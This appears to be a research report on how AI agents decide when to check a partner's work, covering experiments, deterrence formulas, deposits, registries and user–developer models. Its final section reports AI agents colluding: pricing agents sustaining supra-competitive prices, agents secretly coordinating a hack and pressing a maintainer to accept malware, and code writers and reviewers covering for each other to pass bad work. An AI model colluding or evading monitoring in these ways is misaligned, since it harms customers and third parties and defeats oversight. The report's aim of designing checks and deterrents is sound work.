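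The timing of the failures made a large difference. When D failed in games 1 and 5 instead of games 1 and 2, the share of checks aimed at D was only 37% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chen suggests that the models condense their history into a short story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" but two separate failures don't form a pattern. The difference could also come from how the agents find out about failures. After a failure in game 1 they are on alert, so they are likely to check D in game 2 and catch the second failure. By game 5 they may be checking less, and then they see that something went wrong without learning who caused it.

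The Claude models clearly did not follow TUC's rule. If each game counts as one round and the threshold is three, a TUC player would begin to check less after game 7 whether D failed in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5, because its tally depends only on how many good and bad results it has seen.

Failures in games 4 and 5 are a harder test, because by then a TUC player would already trust D. Checking at a rate of 0.25, it would have a 44% chance of noticing at least one of the two failures. If it noticed one, it would check D in every later game. Otherwise, it would keep checking at the same rate. The models reacted less sharply, and not all in the same direction. In the last three games, Claude Opus 4.6 aimed 39% of its checks at D, compared with 55% when the two failures had come at the start, as if D's early good record still counted. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a larger share of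 their checks at D when it had failed after a good start. GPT-5.1's share was 92%, compared with 82% after early failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 43%, compared with 21%.

Unlike TUC, which never goes back to checking less after it has lost trust, the models regained some trust. Chen found that they checked D less as it went on giving right answers, although most did not return within 11 games to the level of checking they reached with a partner that had never failed. Trust formed within a few games but came back more slowly. Regaining trust slowly may help against exploiters, but no partner in the experiment tried to exploit the models' trust.

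### Why the agents that checked least scored highest

The next table sets the number of checks beside the average score per agent, out of a possible four.

| Model | Checks per game, D always right | Score, D always right | Score, D wrong in games 1 and 2 | Score, D wrong in games 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.4 | 3.80 | 2.87 | 2.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 3.79 | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.2 | 3.44 | 2.38 | 2.11 |
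| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.39 | 2.68 | 2.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.03 |

Chen concludes that models that form trust earn more. When D was reliable, the fewer checks a model made, the higher it scored, but the scores matched the reduction in checks less closely. GPT-5.4 Mini outscored both Claude models because it had never checked much, even though it cut back much less than they did. When D failed, the middle of the ranking changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from almost the best score to the second worst, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost relatively little.

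Checks explain only part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's low score. They used up about 1.9 coins per agent, which would have left 2.1 if everyone had escaped. The rest of the loss came from deaths. Across the schedules with failures, only 44% of its agents survived, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of the deaths happened because nobody had volunteered.

The game's rules make checking very costly. An agent that checks spends a coin and uses up its turn, and if no teammate volunteers that round, each of the four agents has a one in four chance of dying. If an agent with four coins doubts one part of the password and checks it while no teammate volunteers, it has three coins left and a 75% chance of surviving the round, so it can expect at most 2.25 coins. If it volunteers instead, it can expect four coins times the probability that the password is right. Volunteering is therefore better unless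 the agent thinks that probability is below 56%. Few software buyers would accept a delivery at those odds, but most of them face much less risk from waiting a day.

Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safe policy. That is true when delay is dangerous, as in an emergency, but these scores are of little use for deciding how much an agent should check when checking causes no delay.

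### Models that pay for useless checks

Judging whether an agent checks too much or too little requires knowing the best amount. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, calculated it for 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on it, test it or help it. The prompt states every cost and probability, so they could work out exactly which choice at each step has the lowest expected cost, counting both the immediate cost and the effect on later decisions.

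In one scenario, a partner does three jobs, and the model can either delegate each job or pay for a backup that is certain to succeed. The first and third jobs are of the same type. The partner has a 0.70 probability of being good at that type, and it succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 30% of the time if it is not. If it succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good rises to 0.875. A software update then has a 40% chance of redrawing the partner's ability, with even odds that the new ability is good. This lowers the probability that it is good to 0.725 and makes its chance of success at the third job 73.5%. A failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, less than the 3.50 for the backup. If the partner had failed at the first job, delegating the third would have an expected cost of 5.88, and the model should pay for the backup. The result of the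 second job is irrelevant because that job is of a different type.

Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios, and the others did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Averaged over all decisions, including the correct ones, the models' choices raised the expected cost by between 0.2% and 8% of the difference between the best and the worst option. Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in only 7% of its decisions, but its average increase was 3.7%, so its average mistake raised the expected cost by roughly half of that difference.

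In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before work began. The test was worth its price in 42 of them.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Worthwhile tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
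| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

The models erred mostly by testing too much. Together they ran a test in 48% of the cases where they should not have, and skipped one in 7% of the cases where it was worthwhile. Some of the needless tests were useful but cost more than they saved. In a scenario about an archive, six of the seven models ran a test that cost 0.30 and lowered later costs by 0.046 on average. But 61 of the 108 needless tests had no value, because the model's best next step would have been the same whatever the result. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to look, cites earlier work that also found that language models pay for checks that cannot change their decision.

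Some models that bought needless tests also missed information they could have gained from ordinary work. Suppose two advisers each suggest a route. Reserving both routes has a slightly lower expected cost at first than relying on one adviser (1.837 versus 1.860), but it reveals only that at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost over all three steps from 9.28 to 8.68. In the 15 scenarios with this structure, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the more informative option every time, Claude Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart in which the model could buy the information as an explicit audit, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose correctly in all seven counterparts. It seems to recognize information only when it is labeled as a check.

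The models' mistakes don't appear to come mainly from misjudging the partner's reliability. On 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would have reached. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones.

Models can also adjust in the right direction but be too cautious. In one case, the best choice was a basic contract if the partner had just succeeded and a more expensive performance contract if it had just failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure. Measuring only whether the models became more careful after a failure would have missed this mistake.

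A test that this standard counts as needless can still be useful with a self-interested partner. In the testing scenarios, the partner's reliability doesn't depend on whether the model tests it, but a partner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may cooperate only because it expects checks. If GPT-5.6 Sol stopped buying checks because it was sure the partner would pass, the partner could safely defect. Claude Sonnet 5's habit of buying tests it doesn't need could deter defection better. No one has tested either model in that situation.

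### People who pay to check a partner

Some experiments with people have gone further by using real partners who could profit from cheating. Perret and colleagues cite two studies of trust games in which people could pay for information about the other player.

In *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions* (Ma, Sanfey and Ma, 2020), 37 participants decided whether to invest €6 in a stranger, who would receive four times that amount and either split it evenly or keep it all. Before deciding, a participant could turn over up to 25 tiles, each showing whether the stranger had repaid an earlier investor. The strangers were simulated. Participants turned over fewer tiles when each one cost five cents, and fewer when the results were consistent. They also turned over fewer when they believed the stranger would find out how many they had checked, and most thought being seen to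 check would make the stranger less likely to repay. In theory, visible checks help sustain cooperation, but they may also offend human partners.

The researchers compared several rules for when people stop looking. The worst-fitting rule, which was much like TUC's threshold, was to stop when good results outnumbered bad ones, or bad ones outnumbered good ones, by a set number. The best-fitting rule was to stop once one's estimate of the stranger's reliability was certain enough. The two rules can disagree sharply. A partner with three good results and none bad has the same lead of three as a partner with ten good and seven bad, so TUC would start to trust both. Someone who began with no expectations would estimate the first partner's reliability at 80% and the second's at 58%, and would be more certain about the second, having learned that it is mediocre.

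That game involved a single decision. In the experiment by Goeschl and Jarke mentioned earlier, pairs played 12 rounds. In each round, one player could invest in the other, who could then share the proceeds or keep most of them. When checks were free, investors checked every time. When a check cost five tokens, a third of what an investor gained from a partner who shared, they checked after 47% of their investments. From round 6 on, they skipped the check more often than not.

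This decline probably has another cause besides the known end of the game. In the individual records, investors checked less only if they had seen their partner share early on, which is what we would expect if they were responding to their partner's record, as TUC does.

The investors' partners correctly expected fewer checks as the game went on, and those who cheated thought a check less likely (47% on average) than those who shared (68%). Investors' share of the pair's earnings fell from 47% in the first six rounds to 39% in the last six. When checks were free or automatic, investors received about 45% in the last six rounds.

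A rough calculation from the payoffs suggests why cheating increased when it did. A partner who kept most of the money gained 25 tokens immediately. If the investor found out and never invested again, the partner lost at least 10 tokens in each remaining round. With a 47% chance of a check, cheating was not worthwhile if at least about six rounds remained. So checking at the average rate protected an investor for roughly the first half of the game.

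The published version of the study added a condition in which nobody could check. Goeschl and Jarke report that pairs in this condition still achieved almost half of the possible gain. Many people evidently share even when nobody can check, which makes human partners easier to trust without checking than purely self-interested partners would be.

Chen's game doesn't include cheating partners like these. D fails on a fixed schedule, gains nothing by it and doesn't become less careful when the checks stop. Its failures are also usually obvious, because someone dies, whereas a set of fake tests can go unnoticed for months. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a partner's competence, but not whether they would resist a trust-based defector, which behaves perfectly until its partner relaxes its checks.

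*How Monitoring Influences Trust* describes repeated trust games in which people misjudged partners they had monitored. The partners behaved well when they knew in advance that they would be monitored and exploited the other player when they knew they would not be. The other players took the good behavior under monitoring as a sign of good character, and wrongly trusted their partners once they could no longer monitor them. An agent that stops checking because its partner has passed every check so far is also inferring good character from monitored behavior.

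## What reduces the checking that cooperation needs

An agent doesn't have to judge its partner's character if defection would cost the partner more than it brings in. As shown earlier, a checking rate of p deters a self-interested partner if p is at least (T − R)/L, where L is what the partner can expect to lose when a check exposes it. If the agent then stops cooperating for good, L is the value of the lost future cooperation, w(R − P)/(1 − w). If the partner also forfeits a deposit F, the lowest rate that deters it becomes

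p = (T − R)(1 − w) / [w(R − P) + F(1 − w)].

The table changes one term at a time. Its figures, and the calculations below without a citation, were derived for this report, not taken from a published model. They assume the partner believes the agent will check.

| Expected rounds (r) | Lowest checking rate | If defecting gains only 0.5 | With a deposit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none is enough | none is enough | 10% |
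| 2 | 100% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 25% | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.20% |

### Long relationships and lasting identities

When the expected length of a relationship falls from 50 rounds to 10 (w = 0.9), the lowest checking rate rises from 2% to 11%. The expected number of checks per relationship hardly changes, rising from 1.02 to 1.11, because r × p always equals 1/w. Dividing 500 rounds of work among ten suppliers instead of giving it all to one therefore raises the number of checks an agent needs from about one to about ten.

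The threat of losing future cooperation deters a partner from defecting only if the partner can't regain that cooperation under a new name. ERC-8004's Identity Registry gives each agent a lasting public identifier, but Xiong and colleagues found that people created identifiers in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions registered 15,607 agents, nearly half of the total. An identifier is also a transferable token, so a defector could buy one with a good record.

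Suppose an exposed partner can find a new victim by the next round under a new name that costs K. Exposure then costs it only K, so p × K must be at least 1 to deter defection. At p = 0.25, a new name would have to cost 4, the earnings from four rounds of cooperation. Honest newcomers would also have to pay this fee, which would take 8% of their expected earnings from a 50-round relationship and 40% from a ten-round one. A waiting period could replace the fee, but a defector could get around it by registering spare names in advance.

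An alternative is to tie an agent's name to a person or company that can't easily disappear. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that conventional platforms can require verified payment details or business credentials, and that a known company faces legal liability. If anyone can register an agent without such ties, the agent may have little to lose except its record.

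### Smaller gains from defecting

Halving what a partner gains by defecting halves the required rate of checking. Splitting the work can reduce this gain. If each round's delivery comes in ten parts and the agent can stop after any of them, faking one part gains only 0.1. The agent still needs about one check for every 49 rounds of work, but each check covers a tenth as much. An agent that checks the first part also loses only 0.1, instead of 1, to a stranger that always defects. Splitting doesn't work for jobs whose parts are hard to judge separately, such as a program whose security depends on how its pieces fit together.

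Escrow also reduces what a provider can gain by cheating. Under ERC-8183, a standard that developers proposed for Ethereum in February 2026, the client puts the payment for a task into a shared account, and an evaluator decides whether to release it to the provider or refund it. A provider that delivers an imitation of the work earns nothing if the evaluator notices. But the evaluator still has to check the work, because if it approves everything unread, providers can profit from imitations again.

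A good record can increase the gain from cheating, because it attracts bigger jobs. Gatta and colleagues build their model around this trade-off, in which reputation makes an agent's future more valuable but also leads clients to entrust it with more that it could steal. In the running example, a partner that faces checks at a rate of 0.25 expects to lose about 12 by defecting, so it will cheat on a job where cheating gains more than 12 times the usual amount. If the gain is more than 49 times the usual amount, even a guaranteed check afterwards won't deter it, so the agent relying on it would need a deposit or a smaller job.

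*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a payment scheme that limits how much a buyer can lose. It criticizes buyers that base payment decisions directly on a reputation score, since the score doesn't cap their losses. Under the scheme, an operator can't get honest agents to entrust more in total to its accounts by adding fake ones. Such a cap doesn't stop an agent from earning a high limit through real work and then defecting.

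### Deposits

A deposit adds directly to L, so a deposit of 1 deters as much as one more expected round of cooperation. It therefore helps most in short relationships. At w = 0.9, a deposit of 10 cuts the required checking rate from 11% to about 5%, while at w = 0.98 it makes little difference. In a single exchange, where there are no future rounds to lose, a checking rate of 10% is enough with a deposit of 10.

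In the ten-round case with ε = 0.25, the lower rate saves the agent about 0.015 per round. The deposit is worth having only if locking up 10 costs the partner less than this saving, which is about 0.15% of the deposit per round. If the agents trade daily, that limit is more than 50% a year, so the deposit is easily worth having. If they trade monthly, the limit is less than 2% a year, so extra checks may be cheaper.

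The agent that reports the defection shouldn't receive the deposit. With w = 0.9, it can expect nine more rounds of cooperation, worth at most 9, so it would gain by making a false accusation and collecting the deposit of 10. The system can remove this incentive by destroying the deposit or paying it to someone else. It also needs an independent judge, because an agent could still falsely accuse a partner it wants to harm.

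Gatta and colleagues study deposits that grow with the amount of money an agent handles, known as staking and slashing. They compare what the agent could steal in one period with what it would earn honestly in that period. Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee, could steal everything it handles, and can start again under a new name for free. If locking up money costs it 1% per period, the required deposit is about 96% of the amount handled, and locking it up uses about a fifth of the fee. This calculation ignores future business, so a smaller deposit may be enough if the agent values its record. Gatta and colleagues also warn that a deposit makes honest work less profitable and can change how much effort an honest agent puts in.

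### Sharing the results of checks

If several clients tell one another when they find a defection, a partner that defects against one risks losing them all. Suppose ten clients each expect 50 rounds with the same partner and all leave when any of them catches it defecting. Each then needs to check only about 0.2% of rounds instead of 2%, even if the partner plans to defect against all ten in the same round. In ten-round relationships, the rate falls from 11% to 1.2%.

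Sharing also weakens each client's reason to check. A client that never checks still benefits from the other nine clients' checks, just as an AllC player benefits from TFT players. If all ten reason this way, nobody checks. The clients could avoid this by paying for checks from a common fund, or by sharing results only with clients that contribute.

False reports do more harm when more clients act on them. If false reports end an honest partner's business with probability 1% per round, it can expect about 33 more rounds instead of 49, so it earns less. A partner tempted to cheat also has less to lose, so clients have to check about one and a half times as often.

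Public registries for agents have not yet solved this problem. Xiong and colleagues found that the records in ERC-8004's Reputation Registry don't share a scale, which adds to the problems of missing evidence and coordinated reviewers described earlier. Under the tag "review", some clients rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. On the blockchain Base, one reviewer left 1,181 records about the same agent.

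*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that only 7 addresses wrote feedback for every 100 that registered agents. It concludes that the registries certify that a record exists, but not that the record means anything. Xiong and colleagues propose requiring reviewers to put up a stake, which they lose if someone successfully disputes their report. They also propose capping the combined influence of accounts funded from the same source.

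With current language models, shared records may support cooperation less well than a lasting relationship does, even when the records are accurate. In the *CoopEval* experiments, models gained only about half as much from cooperation when they changed partners and saw each new partner's record as when they kept the same partner.

### Keeping the timing unpredictable

Checking often enough on average doesn't deter a partner that can predict the checks. An agent may make its checks predictable without meaning to, for example by checking only at night, when computing time is cheap.

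A fixed budget can cause the same problem. If an agent checks one randomly chosen round in every 49, and its partner sees the check in round 10, the partner can defect in the remaining 39 without being checked. It is safer to decide separately at random in each round whether to check, as the trusting users in the model by Bashir and colleagues do. The number of checks will then vary, so the agent needs some money in reserve.

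The partner must also not learn about a check before it delivers. An agent can avoid warning its partner by always collecting the logs and reading a random few, instead of asking for access before a check. The committed random seed described earlier lets the partner verify afterwards that the agent followed its rule, but doesn't let it predict which logs the agent will read.

### Users and AI developers

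In the model by Bashir and colleagues, developers build either safe or unsafe AI systems, and users choose among five strategies. The table shows how often each strategy would check in ten rounds, with a threshold of three rounds and a reduced checking rate of 0.25.

| User strategy | Checks with a safe developer | Checks with an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
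| Tit-for-Tat: keep using the system only while it is safe | 10 | 10 |
| Trust: check less after repeated cooperation | 4.75 | 10 |
| Distrust: stop using the system after repeated defection, and check less | 10 | 4.75 |

The distrust strategy saves much of what TUC spends on watching a known defector.

Bashir and colleagues find three simple long-run outcomes:

- Users adopt nothing, and developers build unsafe systems. This can last whenever unsafe systems harm their users, however large the penalty for building them.
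- Users adopt unsafe systems. This can last if even an unsafe system is of some benefit to its users and the penalty is smaller than the extra cost of safety.
- Users adopt safe systems. This can last if the penalty is larger than the extra cost of safety.

The first and third outcomes can both be stable under the same rules, so a sufficient penalty doesn't guarantee a good result. Bashir and colleagues conclude that users must also have the resources for at least occasional checks. Trust-based strategies influence which outcome the population reaches and how quickly, but they don't change which outcomes are possible.

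In the third outcome, the penalty has to exceed the extra cost of safety because users have stopped checking. If some keep checking, a smaller penalty is enough. With the penalty of 0.1 used in the earlier calculation, about 11% of users have to check. A penalty of 0.3 lowers that share to 6%, and a penalty of 0.5, which equals the extra cost of safety, lowers it to zero.

The simulations use a penalty of 0.1, well below the cost of safety, and a safe system is worth 4 per round to its user. In a very large population of imitators, developers build safe systems when checks cost little. When a check costs 0.5, safety rises and falls in cycles. When it costs 1, most users at first adopt systems without checking them, developers take advantage of this, and users then abandon the systems.

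Users and developers that learn by trial and error sustain safety at somewhat higher checking costs, because some checking continues as long as they keep experimenting. In one version, users and developers tried a random strategy 10% of the time, and 56% of developers still built safe systems when a check cost 2. When they experimented 1% of the time, safety disappeared at that cost.

These results don't carry over directly to two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each can exploit the other and each may need to check. In the model, only developers can cheat, and a user can leave and earn 0. A developer also serves a population of users, so a careful minority can protect the rest, which can't happen when two agents deal only with each other.

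The model's penalty also differs from a deposit between two agents. An unsafe developer incurs the penalty in every round in which someone uses its system, whether or not that user checks, while a deposit works only if one of the agents discovers the defection. If an outside authority can find and punish defections on its own, the agents need to check less themselves, but someone still has to pay for the authority's checks.

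### When cheap checks help agents collude

Cooperation between two agents can harm others. If two sellers both keep their prices high, each does better than if both compete, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. The sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which keeping prices high is the cooperative action, and their customers pay more when they cooperate. Anything that makes checking easier or less necessary can help such sellers as much as it helps honest trading partners.

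Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model sellers who detect a rival's price cut with some probability and, if they do, return to competitive prices permanently. Their condition for sustaining high prices, solved for the lowest detection probability that satisfies it, is the same as the formula above without a deposit.

The researchers then had pairs of language-model agents set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents were versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1, and nobody told them to collude. When both took future profits into account and saw each other's past prices, they charged 22% more than the competitive price on average. When one couldn't see its rival's prices, the excess fell to 7%. With GPT-5-mini, the same change lowered the excess from 57% to 42%, so hiding one seller's prices reduced collusion but left much of it in place.

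The experiment doesn't show that weaker detection caused the drop. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller without data kept its price at $1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to raise both prices. That seller may have been unable to coordinate, rather than unable to detect cheating.

Data from petrol stations show the opposite effect. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a market where one retailer lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. Competition weakened and profit margins rose. They explain that not knowing its rivals' prices committed the retailer to its own. Their earlier theoretical paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (2024), warns that removing only one seller from a price-sharing platform may not stop coordination. Cutting off one seller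 is therefore an unreliable remedy, even though it worked in the laboratory.

Agents can collude on more than prices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. It predicts that achieving cooperation while avoiding collusion will be a difficult balance.

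The same conditional strategy can support both good cooperation and collusion, so a designer can't tell them apart by how two agents treat each other. Reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough either. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models as pricing agents and found that the model whose reasoning best matched how it set prices still charged more than the competitive price.

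What the agents check is more informative. A buyer of software tests needs to inspect the tests but doesn't need to know what its supplier's competitors charge. A seller that monitors a rival's prices is checking how the rival treats its customers. Sellers can have legitimate reasons to look at public prices, so such monitoring is only a warning sign, though a stronger one if the sellers pool private data.

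US courts and prosecutors look at similar facts. In July 2026, a federal appeals court considered a lawsuit against casino hotels in Atlantic City that had given private data on prices and occupancy to the same pricing software. According to 商傳媒's *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, the hotels allegedly followed about 90% of the software's recommendations. The court said using an algorithm isn't anticompetitive in itself but found the claim of collusion plausible. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a US Justice Department official advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go.

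The same rule would help designers of agent registries. Recording which deliveries failed their tests helps future buyers, but recording a seller's prices or revenues can help its rivals monitor it. ERC-8004 lets clients record either kind of information, and Xiong and colleagues found 730 records on Base that listed agents' revenues.

A designer can also measure the effect on outsiders, for example by comparing what customers pay when the agents can see one another's prices and when none of them can. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) simulates a regulator that uses such a measure to charge agents for the expected harm from prices above the competitive level. The charge shrinks as prices fall. Keppo and colleagues found that instructing GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion also removed the excess, but they note that companies may have no reason to include the instruction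 and that a regulator may be unable to verify whether they did.

A designer can also use the formula to make cooperation harder to sustain when two agents might cover for each other. Suppose one agent writes code, another reviews it, and each can do the other a favor by letting bad work through. With the running payoffs, a writer that expects 49 more jobs has plenty of time to return a permanent reviewer's favors. If the system instead picks a reviewer at random from a pool of 50 for each job, the writer expects to meet the same reviewer again less than once on average. The future favors at stake are then too small to keep either agent cooperating, even if each can see everything the other does. This protection fails if the reviewers share records of who returned favors, because the writer then has a lasting relationship with the whole pool.
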